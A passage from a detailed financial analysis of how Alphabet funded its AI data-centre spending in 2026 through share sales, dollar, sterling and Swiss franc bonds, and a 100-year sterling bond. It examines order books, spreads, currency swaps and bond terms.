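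Alphabet could raise the remaining $40 billion through an "at-the-market" programme, which lets a company sell new shares in small amounts at the current price, if and when it chooses. Alphabet said it would use this money mainly for the tax due when employees receive their shares. It had been holding back some of each employee's shares and paying the tax in cash from its own funds. These payments account for most of the $14.2 billion in the 2025 accounts, and the equivalent outlay was $12.1 billion in the first half of 2026.

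About $50 billion of the $85 billion or $90 billion was immediate new money, and the rest was mostly meant to keep an existing tax expense from using up cash. Headlines that attributed the whole amount to AI therefore exaggerated. But cash no longer needed for that expense can be spent on servers, so the distinction matters less for Alphabet's budget than for the headline figure.

The share sale is the best evidence that Alphabet was not raising money only because lenders were offering good terms. A confident company should prefer debt, for the reasons given above, and Alphabet could still borrow easily. Most likely, it expected several more years of heavy spending and did not want to fund all of it with debt. Lango told clients that Alphabet was now using shareholders' money instead of its own cash, and called this a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of demand. The share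 sale was good news for the people who had bought bonds in February, because the new money made Alphabet safer to lend to and shareholders' claims rank behind theirs.

### What Alphabet has already promised to pay

In February, Alphabet could still have got through 2026 by spending less, but it has since signed contracts that make cutting back harder. Its third-quarter report listed $924.4 billion in purchase commitments for chips, servers, electricity and video rights, among other things (cited in Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is about five times what its operations had brought in over the previous twelve months.

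When Alphabet buys a server under one of these contracts, the payment will count toward that year's capital expenditure, so the commitments are not in addition to the spending forecasts. Spread evenly over five years, the $924.4 billion would come to about $185 billion a year, so Alphabet has already promised to keep spending at roughly its present rate. How binding that promise is depends on the cancellation terms, and companies can often renegotiate with suppliers who hope for future orders.

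Alphabet had also agreed to $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started, for data centres and energy, more than double the $58.5 billion it disclosed at the time of the February sale. It had given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centres and power equipment. If a tenant stops paying the rent on one of those buildings, Alphabet may have to pay it. None of this counts as debt today, and in good times Alphabet may never have to pay anything on the guarantees. But if demand for AI falls, tenants who rent data centres for AI are likely to fail at about the same time, while Alphabet's own cloud business would also be losing customers.

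Customers have also made commitments to Alphabet. Its backlog of signed orders was $567.7 billion at the end of September, compared with the $240 billion it had reported for Google Cloud in February. These orders support the spending, but Alphabet must pay for electricity, staff and equipment before any of the revenue becomes profit. Some of the orders also come from companies in which Google has an interest, including a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which it holds a minority stake.

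### Six-year servers and forty-year debt

Servers account for about 60% of Alphabet's capital expenditure, and Alphabet spreads the cost of a server over about six years in its accounts. Several of its bonds run for forty years, and one runs for a hundred. Critics object that the company will still be paying for servers long after it has scrapped them.

Suppose Alphabet buys $1 billion of servers that last six years, using a forty-year bond at 5%. To pay back the $1 billion with interest over those six years, the servers must earn about $197 million a year after electricity and other running costs. If they do, Alphabet can put the money towards replacements, and the 34 years left on the bond don't matter. If they earn only $50 million a year, they cover the interest, so the problem isn't apparent until the sixth year, when the servers are worthless and Alphabet still owes $1 billion and needs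 another $1 billion to replace them.

If servers never earn back their cost, a long bond can hide that failure for years, whereas a six-year loan would expose it when the loan fell due. But the bond doesn't cause the loss, which is the same however the company paid for the servers.

Lenders also have a claim on Alphabet as a whole rather than on particular machines, so search advertising revenue can cover the interest if the servers don't earn enough. The mismatch between long debt and short-lived chips would be dangerous for a small company whose only business was renting out AI chips. Short debt would be more dangerous still, because the company might have to find new lenders just as its chips were losing value. Much of Alphabet's debt is also far shorter than the 100-year bond. About half of the euro bonds it sold in May fall due by 2034, as do 80% of the yen bonds. And some of the spending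 goes on buildings and power connections, which last for decades.

This reply is convincing for about the next ten years. Whether it holds in 2056 depends on what the whole company is worth then, and investors are worried about search advertising. Gerut reported that growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, and that some analysts feared AI products were replacing ordinary searches. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in the hours after the third-quarter results, a loss of over $280 billion in market value.

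The cost of the servers has also barely reduced Alphabet's profits so far, because the company records it gradually, as depreciation. Depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, while capital expenditure was $51.4 billion. If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026 and 60% of it goes on servers, those servers will add about $20 billion of depreciation a year over six years, nearly as much as the $21.1 billion Alphabet recorded on all its property and equipment in 2025. If the servers last only four years, the added depreciation rises to $30 billion a year.

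So far Google Cloud, which rents computing power and sells AI services to other companies, has grown fast enough to absorb such costs. Its revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is a profit of about 36 cents per dollar of revenue. This margin somewhat overstates the unit's profitability, because Alphabet books much of the cost of developing its general AI models elsewhere in its accounts. Some of the growth also came from sales of TPU systems, which customers may not repeat next year. Even with a generous allowance for both, Google Cloud earns far more than it did when Alphabet sold the February bonds.

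Lenders often look at interest cover, which is operating income divided by interest. In the last quarter of 2025, Alphabet's operating income was 120 times its interest bill. The ratio is much lower now, but still very high. Alphabet's debt in June plus the bonds it has sold since comes to about $140 billion. At an average rate of 5%, the interest would be $7 billion a year, and operating income at the third quarter's rate would cover it 23 times. If the debt doubled and operating income halved, operating income would still cover the interest almost six times. In November, Moody's and S&P gave Alphabet's new bonds the same ratings and outlook as in February.

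But interest cover leaves out capital expenditure, and a company can have plenty of operating income and still run short of cash, as Alphabet did in the second and third quarters. Alphabet can pay its lenders comfortably as long as it can slow its spending when it has to. It has already agreed to $924.4 billion of purchases, so slowing its spending would take longer now than it would have in February.

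## The $20 billion dollar sale and what its orders show

Nearly two-thirds of the money Alphabet raised in February came from seven bonds in US dollars, which it sold on 9 February. Investors bid for more than $100 billion of them, five times the amount on sale. *Alphabet taps global markets in AI arms race* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says investors appeared to have pushed aside their fears about AI debt. The bids are weaker evidence of this than they look, because bidding is free and investors often bid for more than they want.

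| Due | Amount | Coupon, and approximate yield | Basis points over Treasuries | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.5 billion | 3.70% | 27 | $92.5 million |
| 2031 | $3 billion | 4.10% | 43 | $123 million |
| 2033 | $3 billion | 4.40% | 53 | $132 million |
| 2036 | $4.25 billion | 4.80% | 63 | $204 million |
| 2046 | $1.5 billion | 5.50% | 75 | $82.5 million |
| 2056 | $4 billion | 5.65% | 83 | $226 million |
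| 2066 | $1.75 billion | 5.75% | 95 | $100.6 million |

The amounts and coupons come from the notice Alphabet filed on 13 February, and the spreads come from MNI's *Corporate Bond Update* (2026). Treasuries are US government bonds. Banks normally set a coupon at a round number just below the yield and sell the bond for slightly less than its face value, so the yields were probably a few hundredths of a percentage point above the coupons.

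Most of the interest Alphabet pays on these bonds reflects the general level of interest rates. The US government sells no bond longer than 30 years, so traders compare the 2066 bond with the 30-year Treasury, which yielded about 4.8% at the time. Only about a sixth of the interest on the 2066 bond is extra pay for lending to Alphabet rather than to the government. On the 2029 bond, the extra is 27 basis points, or $2,700 a year on a loan of $1 million.

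This was Alphabet's largest dollar bond sale; its previous record was the $17.5 billion it raised in November 2025. But Oracle had sold $25 billion a week earlier and Meta had sold $30 billion in October 2025, and both drew more orders than Alphabet did. Meta's sale was the largest ever by a highly rated company that was not paying for a takeover, according to Reuters' *Alphabet's debt raise fuels forecasts for record year in corporate bond sales* (2026).

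### How the banks build an order book

A bond sale works much like an auction, except that the banks decide who gets the bonds. They begin by suggesting a spread for each tranche, which traders call guidance or price talk. For the 2066 bond they suggested about 120 basis points. Opening guidance is usually deliberately generous because an attractive spread brings in early bids, and a fast-filling order book encourages other investors to join.

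Fund managers and insurers then send in bids. Each bid is for a stated amount of one tranche and may include a limit. For example, a pension fund might ask for $20 million of the 2066 bond, but only at a spread of 105 basis points or more. The banks add up the bids and tell investors how the total is growing.

When bids far exceed the planned sale, the borrower can sell more bonds, pay a lower spread, or both. Alphabet sold $20 billion of bonds when the market had expected $15 billion, and cut the spread on the 2066 bond from about 120 basis points to 95.

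Each cut in the spread drives some bidders away. The pension fund with a limit of 105 drops out before the spread reaches 95, and other investors stay but ask for fewer bonds. The banks usually cut in one or two steps to see how many bids remain. If they cut too far, they may have to sell the last of the bonds to investors who don't much want them.

When the spread is final, the banks divide the bonds among the remaining bidders. They don't have to give everyone the same share, and they tend to favour long-term holders, as Ashworth expected with the 100-year bond, because investors who resell on the first day push the price down and annoy those who kept their bonds. Finally, the banks add the agreed spread to the current Treasury yield and set the coupon and price.

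### What the lower spread saved

A saving of 25 basis points on $1.75 billion comes to $4.375 million a year, or $175 million over 40 years. Because most of that lies far in the future, it is worth about $68 million today when discounted at the bond's own 5.75%.

Alphabet probably never expected to pay 120 basis points, though, so this sum overstates how much the orders saved it. Oracle cut the spread on its 40-year bond by a similar amount the week before, from about 225 basis points to 195, according to The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026), another Bloomberg reprint. If banks routinely start 25 or 30 basis points too high, a cut of that size shows only that the sale went normally.

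The new-issue concession is a better measure. It is the extra yield a borrower offers on a new bond over its own similar bonds already trading. If Alphabet's old long bonds had a spread of 90 basis points on the morning of the sale, a new bond at 95 would give the buyer 5 basis points more than an old one, whatever the opening guidance was. In July 2026 Amazon had to offer a concession of 18 to 21 basis points on the longest bonds in a $25 billion sale, according to Fortune (2026). On a bond the size of Alphabet's 2066 tranche, 20 basis points would cost the borrower $3.5 million a year.

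### Why $100 billion of orders is not $100 billion of demand

The first problem is that the order book was $100 billion only "at its peak", according to Bloomberg's report of the following day, carried by Gulf Times (2026). A book usually peaks before the banks make their last cut in the spread, so the peak includes bids from investors who would buy only on better terms than Alphabet finally offered. If a third of the bids had gone by the end, the final book would have been about $67 billion, or 3.3 times the sale. The final book is the more useful number because everyone in it was willing to buy at the actual price.

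Many of the bids that remain are also inflated. A fund that wants $10 million of a bond and expects the banks to fill a fifth of each order will ask for $50 million. If every bidder does the same, $20 billion of real demand turns into $100 billion of orders, about what the banks reported for Alphabet. The total doesn't show how much was padding, but the sale would have gone through even if four-fifths of it was.

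Padding an order is risky, so investors limit it. If other bidders drop out, the fund might receive all $50 million and have to sell the surplus, perhaps at a loss. Investors therefore pad heavily when a deal is popular and hardly at all when it isn't, so orders rise and fall more sharply than demand does.

Inflated orders raise the cover ratio, which is the dollars of orders for each dollar of bonds sold. Apollo (2026), the investment firm, calculated that the ratio for hyperscalers' bonds fell from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July. The ratio for highly rated companies in general fell by only about half a point, according to a second Fortune article (2026), so investors had become more cautious about the hyperscalers in particular. But real demand for the hyperscalers' bonds probably fell by less than the ratio did, because investors who expect to get most of what they ask for have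 no reason to inflate their orders.

The total may include orders from the banks running the sale. AsiaOne reported early orders of about $5 billion for Alphabet's Hong Kong and Singapore bonds in November, including orders from the arranging banks. An arranging bank may have good reasons to buy, but its order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an outside investor.

Some genuine bidders also had no opinion about AI. The market for bonds of highly rated American companies is worth roughly $8 trillion, so Alphabet's new bonds made up about 0.25% of it. A $10 billion fund that copies the whole market would need about $25 million of them to match it. Other bidders hoped for a quick profit. If a new bond gains half a percent on its first day, an investor who receives $10 million of it can sell that day and make $50,000.

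That hope was reasonable here, because all seven dollar bonds rose in price after the sale. Jack Daley, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Bloomberg this showed "there is very much demand for these names". The rise is better evidence of demand than the order book, because the buyers who pushed prices up had to pay for their bonds. By the test Venizelos applied to the 100-year bond, the dollar bonds did well, at least on the first day. The rise also suggests that Alphabet could have borrowed slightly more cheaply.

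Even an honest bid from a long-term investor shows confidence in Alphabet's ability to repay, which isn't the same as confidence in AI. People who want to bet on AI succeeding buy the shares. Nearly $13 billion of the $20 billion falls due by 2036, and Alphabet's operations brought in eight times that total in 2025. An investor could expect most of the new data centres to lose money and still happily lend to Alphabet for three years.

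### What happened in other large sales

The borrowers that lenders trusted most did not draw the most orders, so orders do not measure confidence in a borrower. Large order books did not reliably lead to good results for buyers either.

| Sale | Reported orders | Amount sold | Orders per dollar sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, September 2025 | nearly $88 billion | $18 billion | 4.9 |
| Meta, October 2025 | $125 billion | $30 billion | 4.2 |
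| Alphabet, November 2025 | about $90 billion | $17.5 billion | 5.1 |
| Oracle, February 2026 | $129 billion | $25 billion | 5.2 |
| Alphabet, February 2026 | more than $100 billion | $20 billion | more than 5 |
| Amazon, July 2026 | $62 billion | $25 billion | 2.5 |

The first row comes from Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025), and Amazon's orders come from Zawya's *Amazon aims to raise $25bln from bond sale*. Most of the order totals are peak figures.

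Oracle's February sale is the most useful comparison because it came only a week before Alphabet's and drew a record number of orders. Oracle's credit rating was in the middle of the BBB band, two steps above "junk", the market's name for bonds with a real chance of default. Alphabet's was seven steps higher on S&P's scale. Oracle's bonds had been "trading like junk" for weeks before the sale, as Bloomberg put it, because investors feared its AI spending would take years to pay off, if it ever did.

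Investors changed their minds when Oracle announced, the day before the sale, that it would also raise about $25 billion from shares and similar securities and did not expect to sell any more bonds in 2026. Some investors had expected it to sell $40 billion to $60 billion of bonds that year. Oracle's AI projects had not changed over the weekend. The record orders came largely from relief that the company would borrow less than investors had feared, and perhaps also because this was their only chance that year to buy its new bonds.

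Alphabet and Oracle each had about five dollars of orders for each dollar of bonds, but lenders charged Oracle far more. Oracle's 40-year bond had a spread of 195 basis points and Alphabet's had 95, a difference of $10 million a year on every $1 billion borrowed. Orders alone therefore don't show that lenders thought less well of Oracle.

A high yield can itself attract orders. Hybrid bonds rank behind a company's ordinary, or senior, bonds if the company fails, and they pay more to compensate. According to GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids*, euro hybrids drew orders averaging 4.9 times the amount sold, compared with 3.5 times for senior bonds. Those figures count only the orders left at the final price, so they avoid the problem with peaks. The riskier bonds drew more orders relative to the amount sold, so heavy demand doesn't necessarily mean that investors consider a bond safer.

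Large order books also don't protect buyers from losses. Oracle's September 2025 bonds drew orders for almost five times the amount on sale, then lost value as investors worried about the company's growing debt. The 40-year bond in that sale had a spread of 137 basis points, and four months later Oracle had to pay 195 on a new one. If the old bond's spread had widened by the same 58 basis points, that alone would have cut its price by roughly 8%.

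SpaceX attracted $90 billion of orders for a bond sale in 2026, but its spreads then widened by up to 66 basis points, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. Amazon's July sale had a much cooler reception, yet the spreads on its 30-year and 40-year bonds had barely moved two weeks later. Bank of America called Amazon's sale the weakest new issue by a hyperscaler since Meta's in October, which implies that Meta's was at least as weak despite $125 billion of orders.

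Popular deals can turn out badly for buyers because a large order book lets the borrower cut the spread, and every cut gives the borrower some of the profit that buyers were hoping for. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts Robert Schiffman and Alex Reid thought the spread on Oracle's new 40-year bond might eventually fall by 50 basis points from the opening guidance of 225, which would raise the price of such a bond by about 7%. But Oracle sold it at 195, so the company kept 30 of those 50 basis points and buyers could hope for a gain of only about 3%. Amazon had too few orders to do the same, so it had to leave its buyers some extra yield, which gave them some protection if the market fell.

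### What the spread can show

The dollar order book shows that Alphabet was in no danger of failing to sell its bonds and could sell a third more than the market had expected while also cutting the spread. The terms lenders accepted are a better guide to what they thought of the company, because those terms cost them money.

One of those terms was the lack of protection for lenders in a takeover. Most highly rated companies include this protection, according to The Financial Express (2026), though Oracle's and Meta's bonds lacked it too. Lenders gave up little in Alphabet's case, because hardly anyone could afford to buy a company of its size. Still, borrowers can usually leave out a standard protection only when lenders are keen to buy their bonds.

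The spreads suggest less enthusiasm. Thermo Fisher, a laboratory equipment maker with a lower credit rating than Alphabet, sold $3.8 billion of dollar bonds on the same day. MNI's list allows a direct comparison at four maturities.

| Maturity | Alphabet's spread | Thermo Fisher's spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 43 basis points | 47 basis points |
| 7 years | 53 basis points | 62 basis points |
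| 10 years | 63 basis points | 70 basis points |
| 20 years | 75 basis points | 75 basis points |

Alphabet's spreads were 4 to 9 basis points lower than Thermo Fisher's on five-, seven- and ten-year bonds. On 20-year bonds the two companies' spreads were the same, even though Alphabet had $100 billion of orders. One would expect a larger advantage given Alphabet's better rating and enormous income. Lenders may have wanted a higher yield because the sale was so big, because they expected Alphabet to sell many more bonds, or because they had doubts about its AI spending. It isn't clear from the spreads which of these mattered most.

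Alphabet's August sale attracted more orders than before, about $115 billion, but the company also paid higher yields, as Dina reported.

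## Why Alphabet also borrowed in sterling and Swiss francs

The day after the dollar sale, Alphabet borrowed the equivalent of $11.4 billion in sterling and Swiss francs, two currencies in which it had never sold bonds. Borrowing in sterling cost more than borrowing in dollars. Interest rates in francs were much lower, and Alphabet pays 0.427% a year on its shortest Swiss bond, compared with 3.70% on the dollar bond due in the same year. But hedging against a rise in the franc cancels most of that saving, so Alphabet probably had other reasons for borrowing in francs.

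### The two debuts

Alphabet sold five bonds in each currency. The table uses the terms that Alphabet's lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb, announced, and leaves out the £1 billion bond due in 2126.

| Due | Sterling amount | Sterling coupon | Franc amount | Franc coupon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | £750 million | 4.125% | CHF 905 million | 0.427% |
| 2032 | £1.25 billion | 4.625% | CHF 700 million | 0.89% |
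| 2036 | none | | CHF 575 million | 1.2525% |
| 2041 | £1.25 billion | 5.5% | CHF 455 million | 1.5823% |
| 2051 | none | | CHF 420 million | 1.8675% |
| 2058 | £1.25 billion | 5.875% | none | |

The four sterling bonds in the table had spreads of 45 to 60 basis points over gilts, with the 2029 bond at 45. According to 9fin, a news service for debt investors, gilt yields had jumped on the Monday because the prime minister, Keir Starmer, was under pressure to resign. 9fin found that the jump had little effect on the deal, although higher gilt yields do mean a higher coupon for the life of the bond.

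Both sales were the largest by any company in their markets. The previous sterling record was £3 billion, set in 2016 by National Grid, the British electricity and gas network company. Alphabet sold almost twice as much. In Switzerland, Alphabet beat the drugmaker Roche's 2022 record of CHF 3 billion by only CHF 55 million. During the sale, Capital Brief's *Alphabet seeks to raise USD11b from additional bond sales* reported a minimum size of CHF 2.75 billion, which would not have broken the record.

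Investors bid for about £30 billion of the sterling bonds, or £5.45 for every £1 on sale. The 100-year bond drew £9.5 billion of those bids, and the other four drew about £4.60 for every £1 on sale. According to IFR's *Firing on all cylinders*, National Grid had drawn £6.4 billion of orders for its £3 billion of bonds, or about £2.10 for every £1.

Nick Hayes noted that the bids for Alphabet's sterling bonds exceeded companies' total sales of senior sterling bonds in 2025. That comparison makes Alphabet's sale look bigger than it was, because the bids were inflated, while the 2025 total counts only bonds that investors actually bought. The £5.5 billion Alphabet sold is the fairer figure. It equals at least 18% of a year's sales on Hayes's count, or 11% on the broader measure of about £50 billion a year that Gerrard used in the trade publication Pensions Expert. Even so, one day's borrowing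 made Alphabet the fifth-largest highly rated corporate borrower in the UK market.

### Why a 0.4% coupon isn't cheap money

Alphabet owes about CHF 32 million a year in interest on all its Swiss bonds, or $42 million at February's exchange rate. The bonds run for ten years on average. If Alphabet had borrowed the same sum at the 4.80% it pays on its ten-year dollar bond, it would owe about $191 million a year in interest, so the Swiss bonds appear to save it $149 million a year.

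But Alphabet must repay this debt in francs, while it reports its profits and does half its business in dollars. If the franc rises against the dollar, the debt costs more in dollars. A borrower can remove this risk with a currency swap, in which it exchanges one currency for another with a bank and agrees in advance on the terms for exchanging them back.

Suppose that a franc costs $1.30, and that one-year loans cost 0.4% in francs and 3.7% in dollars. A company that needs dollars sells a one-year bond for CHF 100 million with a 0.4% coupon. It gives the francs to a bank and receives $130 million. A year later, the bank returns the CHF 100 million with 0.4% interest, which is what the company owes its bondholders. In exchange, the company returns the $130 million with 3.7% interest, a total of $134.81 million. The company therefore pays the dollar interest rate even though it borrowed in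 francs.

The bank can't charge much less. If it charged only 0.4% on the dollars, anyone could borrow CHF 100 million, swap it for $130 million and lend the dollars at 3.7%. They would earn $4.81 million in interest, pay the bank $0.52 million and keep $4.29 million without taking any currency risk. Traders would do this until banks raised the rate and the profit disappeared. Economists call the result covered interest parity, which means that borrowing costs the same in either currency once the borrower has fixed the future exchange rate.

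The swap in the example sets that future rate at $134.81 million for CHF 100.4 million, or about $1.343 per franc. In general,

future rate = today's rate × (1 + dollar interest rate) ÷ (1 + franc interest rate).

Francs for delivery in a year cost 3.3% more than francs bought today, which cancels the 3.3 percentage points the company seemed to save.

Parity doesn't hold exactly, because banks have to set aside capital for swaps and so don't compete away every small profit. The dollar rate in a swap can therefore differ slightly from the ordinary dollar rate, a gap traders call the cross-currency basis. If the bank in the example charged 3.6% instead of 3.7%, the company would save $130,000. A gap of the same size on all of Alphabet's franc bonds would save about $4 million a year, far less than $149 million. The gap can also go against the borrower, and since the 2008 crisis banks have often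 charged extra for supplying dollars through swaps.

Bloomberg's *Swiss Bond Market Eyes Blowout Sales Boosted by Alphabet’s Debut* (2026) listed "low foreign exchange swap costs" among the Swiss market's attractions but gave no figure. It also quoted Kamal Sharma, a currency strategist at Bank of America, who called borrowing in low-rate countries "another form of carry". A carry trade means borrowing where rates are low and accepting the currency risk, which pays off unless the low-rate currency rises too much. In 2025 the dollar fell 13% against the franc, so a company that borrowed francs at 0.4% for that year without a swap would have paid more than 15% in dollar terms.

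The currency bet is less risky over a longer period. Alphabet's 2036 franc bond will cost it as much as its 2036 dollar bond if the franc rises by about 3.5% a year, from $1.30 to roughly $1.84. If the franc rises more slowly, Alphabet saves money.

A company can also save if foreign lenders charge it a smaller spread. Alphabet doesn't seem to have managed this on its short sterling bonds. The 2029 bond had a spread of 45 basis points over gilts, while the dollar bond due that year had 27 over Treasuries. For long bonds, the sterling spread was smaller, at most 60 basis points on the 2058 bond compared with 83 on the 2056 dollar bond. A difference of 23 basis points on £1.25 billion is worth about £2.9 million a year.

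That pattern makes sense because many British insurers and pension funds need long bonds. It is only rough evidence of a saving, since gilts and Treasuries are not identical benchmarks and a swap could offset part of the difference. The 2058 bond still has a higher coupon than the 2056 dollar bond because the British government itself pays more to borrow than the American government does.

### What Alphabet's filings say about currency risk

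Alphabet doesn't disclose whether it swapped the February bonds into dollars. It does describe another way to manage the currency risk, which is to offset its foreign businesses with debt in the same currency. Suppose its British operations are worth £5 billion and it owes £5 billion. If the pound falls from $1.36 to $1.22, the dollar values of the operations and the debt both fall by $700 million. In that case Alphabet doesn't need a swap, and it can pay the interest with pounds from its British customers.

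In its second-quarter report, Alphabet (2026) said it was using $23.8 billion of foreign-currency debt in this way at the end of June, up from $15.4 billion six months earlier. It didn't name the currencies. At the end of 2025, all its foreign-currency bonds were in euros, and it was using nearly all of them in this way. By the end of June, it had $45.9 billion of foreign-currency bonds and was using only about half of them in this way. Euro bonds made up $25.3 billion of that total, so the $23.8 billion may have included no pounds or francs.

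Sterling debt would suit this purpose, though. The *Quantitative and Qualitative Disclosures About Market Risk* chapter of Alphabet's 2025 annual report lists the company's main foreign currencies as the Australian dollar, the pound, the Canadian dollar, the euro and the yen. By the end of June, Alphabet had sold bonds in all of these except the Australian dollar, which it added in August. The Swiss franc isn't on the list, so Alphabet probably has too little business in francs to match CHF 3 billion of debt.

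It could have swapped the franc bonds instead. The second-quarter accounts suggest, but don't prove, that Alphabet did not swap most of its new foreign debt. It sold about $31 billion of foreign bonds in the first half of the year, yet the face value of its currency contracts barely changed, from $94 billion in December to $93 billion in June. If it had swapped all the new bonds, that total should have risen sharply, unless many older contracts expired at the same time. But the franc bonds are a small part of the $31 billion, so Alphabet could have swapped them without changing the total much.

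If Alphabet left the franc bonds unswapped, it was lucky that the franc had weakened against the dollar by the summer. The bonds were worth $3.97 billion at February's exchange rate and $3.77 billion in the June accounts. The $200 million difference is nearly five years' interest on them. A rise in the franc of the same size would have cost Alphabet about as much.

### Sparing the dollar market

Bankers and investors most often pointed to the amount Alphabet wanted to borrow, rather than to interest rates. American investors might have demanded higher yields if Alphabet had tried to borrow it all from them. Bloomberg reported at the time of the sale that Alphabet had used smaller markets to raise large sums "without overwhelming demand". Andrea Seminara, chief executive of the hedge fund Redhedge, said the hyperscalers were "testing everything, all the available pockets and appetite".

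Borrowing abroad can save money even if each foreign bond costs slightly more than a dollar bond. If Alphabet had raised all $31.4 billion in dollars, the sale would have been larger than Meta's record of $30 billion. If the extra supply had added 5 basis points to the spread on every bond, Alphabet would have paid an extra $15.7 million a year. By borrowing $11.4 billion abroad instead, Alphabet could pay almost 14 basis points more on that part and still break even. Nobody outside the company and its banks knows what the larger sale would have cost, so the saving is hard to verify.

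Bankers were more explicit in May, when Alphabet was selling yen bonds. John Servidea of JPMorgan Chase, which had helped to run Alphabet's sales, said in Bloomberg's *AI Bond Binge Overwhelms Wall Street, Pushes Alphabet Abroad* that a mix of currencies helps to maintain "scarcity value in the US market". Barclays calculated that technology companies had made nearly 40% of the year's sales of highly rated US corporate bonds, excluding those of financial companies. Another Reuters report, *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars*, by Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss, gave the same reason as Servidea for the hyperscalers' foreign sales.

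Alphabet declined to comment on its plans, and bankers earn fees on these sales, so their enthusiasm for new markets proves little. Alphabet's borrowing record is better evidence of its motives. Dollar bonds fell from 68% of its bond debt at the end of 2025 to 54% at the end of June. After February it sold no more dollar bonds until August, although it borrowed in three other currencies in May. It also sold £5.5 billion of bonds in a market where it paid more than at home, which it would have had little reason to do if it were looking only for the lowest coupon.

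Teddy Hodgson of Morgan Stanley, which helped run the yen sale, didn't think any of the big technology companies had exhausted the American market. He saw "a bit of game theory" in their choices, because a company that waits until it needs a foreign market may find its rivals have already borrowed from the same lenders.

Amazon's experience in sterling fits this. It first sold bonds there in September, seven months after Alphabet, and drew final orders of £10.65 billion for £4.25 billion of bonds, according to Bahceli in *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale*. Its ratio of orders to bonds sold was about half of Alphabet's. Amazon's spread on three-year bonds was 53 basis points, not far above Alphabet's 45, but it paid 90 on 12-year bonds and 93 on 19-year ones, while Alphabet had paid no more than 60 even on its 2058 bond. Gordon Shannon, a partner at TwentyFour Asset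 Management, blamed investors' concern about the hyperscalers' continual borrowing. Some of the difference may reflect lenders' opinion of Amazon, or a worse month for selling bonds.

On this evidence, Alphabet borrowed in sterling and Swiss francs mainly to reach more lenders. It may well have saved a little on its long sterling bonds and may also have kept its dollar spreads down. The low coupons on the franc bonds are the weakest evidence that it borrowed cheaply.

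### The Swiss market after the debut

Foreign companies had borrowed in Switzerland before. Danaher, an American maker of laboratory equipment, raised CHF 1.25 billion there in October 2025, and Thermo Fisher and Caterpillar also sold franc bonds that year. Alphabet's sale showed how much more foreign companies could borrow there. GlobalCapital's *Switzerland could be the next feeding ground for hungry hypers* (2026) described the Swiss market as a traditional niche where foreign borrowers found a few extra investors and saved a little money, but one that could now rival the sterling and Australian dollar markets.

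Two weeks after the sale, Christian Spahn, who runs Deutsche Bank's franc bond sales, told Bloomberg that companies had already sold CHF 5.5 billion of bonds in 2026, about 40% ahead of the 2025 pace. He thought the year's total could pass CHF 25 billion. Alphabet accounted for more than half of the CHF 5.5 billion, and without it, sales would have been nearly 40% behind the 2025 pace.

Other companies soon borrowed in francs too. The French industrial gas company Air Liquide sold its first franc bonds that same month. In May Amazon raised CHF 2.82 billion, a little less than Alphabet, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* (2026). *Primärmarkt im Juni* (2026), a monthly review by the Swiss financial news site finews.ch, reports that the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk sold around a billion francs of bonds in June. By early November, 2026 was already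 the busiest year on record for new franc bonds.

It is uncertain how much of this boom Alphabet caused. The headline of Rychlewska (2026), *Franken-Anleihenmarkt boomt dank US-Techkonzernen*, credited the American technology companies, but 2025 had been a record year too, before any of them arrived. Governments, banks and companies sold almost CHF 100 billion of franc bonds that year, according to Bloomberg's *SNB Touts Record Number of New Bonds and Issuers on Swiss Market* (2026). Alphabet's sale equals only about 3% of that. finews.ch's *Primärmarkt im Oktober* (2026) reported that turbulence in other markets also drove foreign borrowers to Switzerland in September, and that Swiss borrowers were especially active in October, when the market passed its old record.

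In February, GlobalCapital asked whether Swiss investors would keep buying such large bond issues once more borrowers came. In November, spreads widened, new sales slowed, and investors who had bought eagerly earlier in the year held back, according to finews.ch's *Primärmarkt im November* (2026). The banks were already preparing for January, usually a busy month for new Swiss bonds.

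## How the 100-year bond is priced

Alphabet sold its 2126 bond at a yield only about 16 basis points above that of its sterling bond due in 2058. Lenders received little extra yield for taking another 68 years of risk on a bond with few legal protections. Whether that was enough depends on how much those later years affect the price, and they affect it less than most people would guess.

### The terms

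The pricing term sheet, which lists the bond's final terms, gives a coupon of 6.125% and a price of £99.732 for each £100 of face value. Alphabet pays £61.25 million in interest once a year and must repay the £1 billion on 13 February 2126.

The term sheet also gives a yield of 6.050%, which is equivalent to 6.142% a year. Gilts pay interest every six months, so sterling traders usually quote yields as twice the six-month rate, here 3.025%. A lender who earns 3.025% twice a year earns 6.142% over the year, because the first payment earns interest in the second half.

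The 100-year bond was priced to yield 120 basis points more than the gilt due in October 2073, which yielded 4.85%. Some reports wrongly said the comparison was with a 10-year gilt.

If sterling is no longer in use when a payment falls due, the bond's terms allow Alphabet to pay in US dollars at the latest official or published exchange rate without defaulting.

### When Alphabet can repay early

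Like the 2029 sterling bond, the 2126 bond has an early-repayment clause, known as a make-whole clause, but Alphabet would discount the remaining payments at the gilt yield plus 20 basis points instead of 10. If Alphabet had used the clause on the day of the sale, when the gilt yield was 4.85%, it would have paid about £120 for each £100 of debt.

Alphabet can repay the bond at face value from August 2125, six months before it falls due. Repaying it that late would make almost no difference to Alphabet or the bondholders.

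The tax clause is a greater risk to holders. Alphabet has promised that if the United States taxes the interest paid to foreign holders, it will usually pay them extra to make up for the tax. If a change in US law triggers that promise, Alphabet may instead repay the whole bond at face value, with as little as ten days' notice. If interest rates had dropped and the bond was trading at £119, holders would get only £100, which they would have to reinvest at the lower rates. Such clauses are standard, but a 100-year bond gives Congress more time to make a tax change that triggers one.

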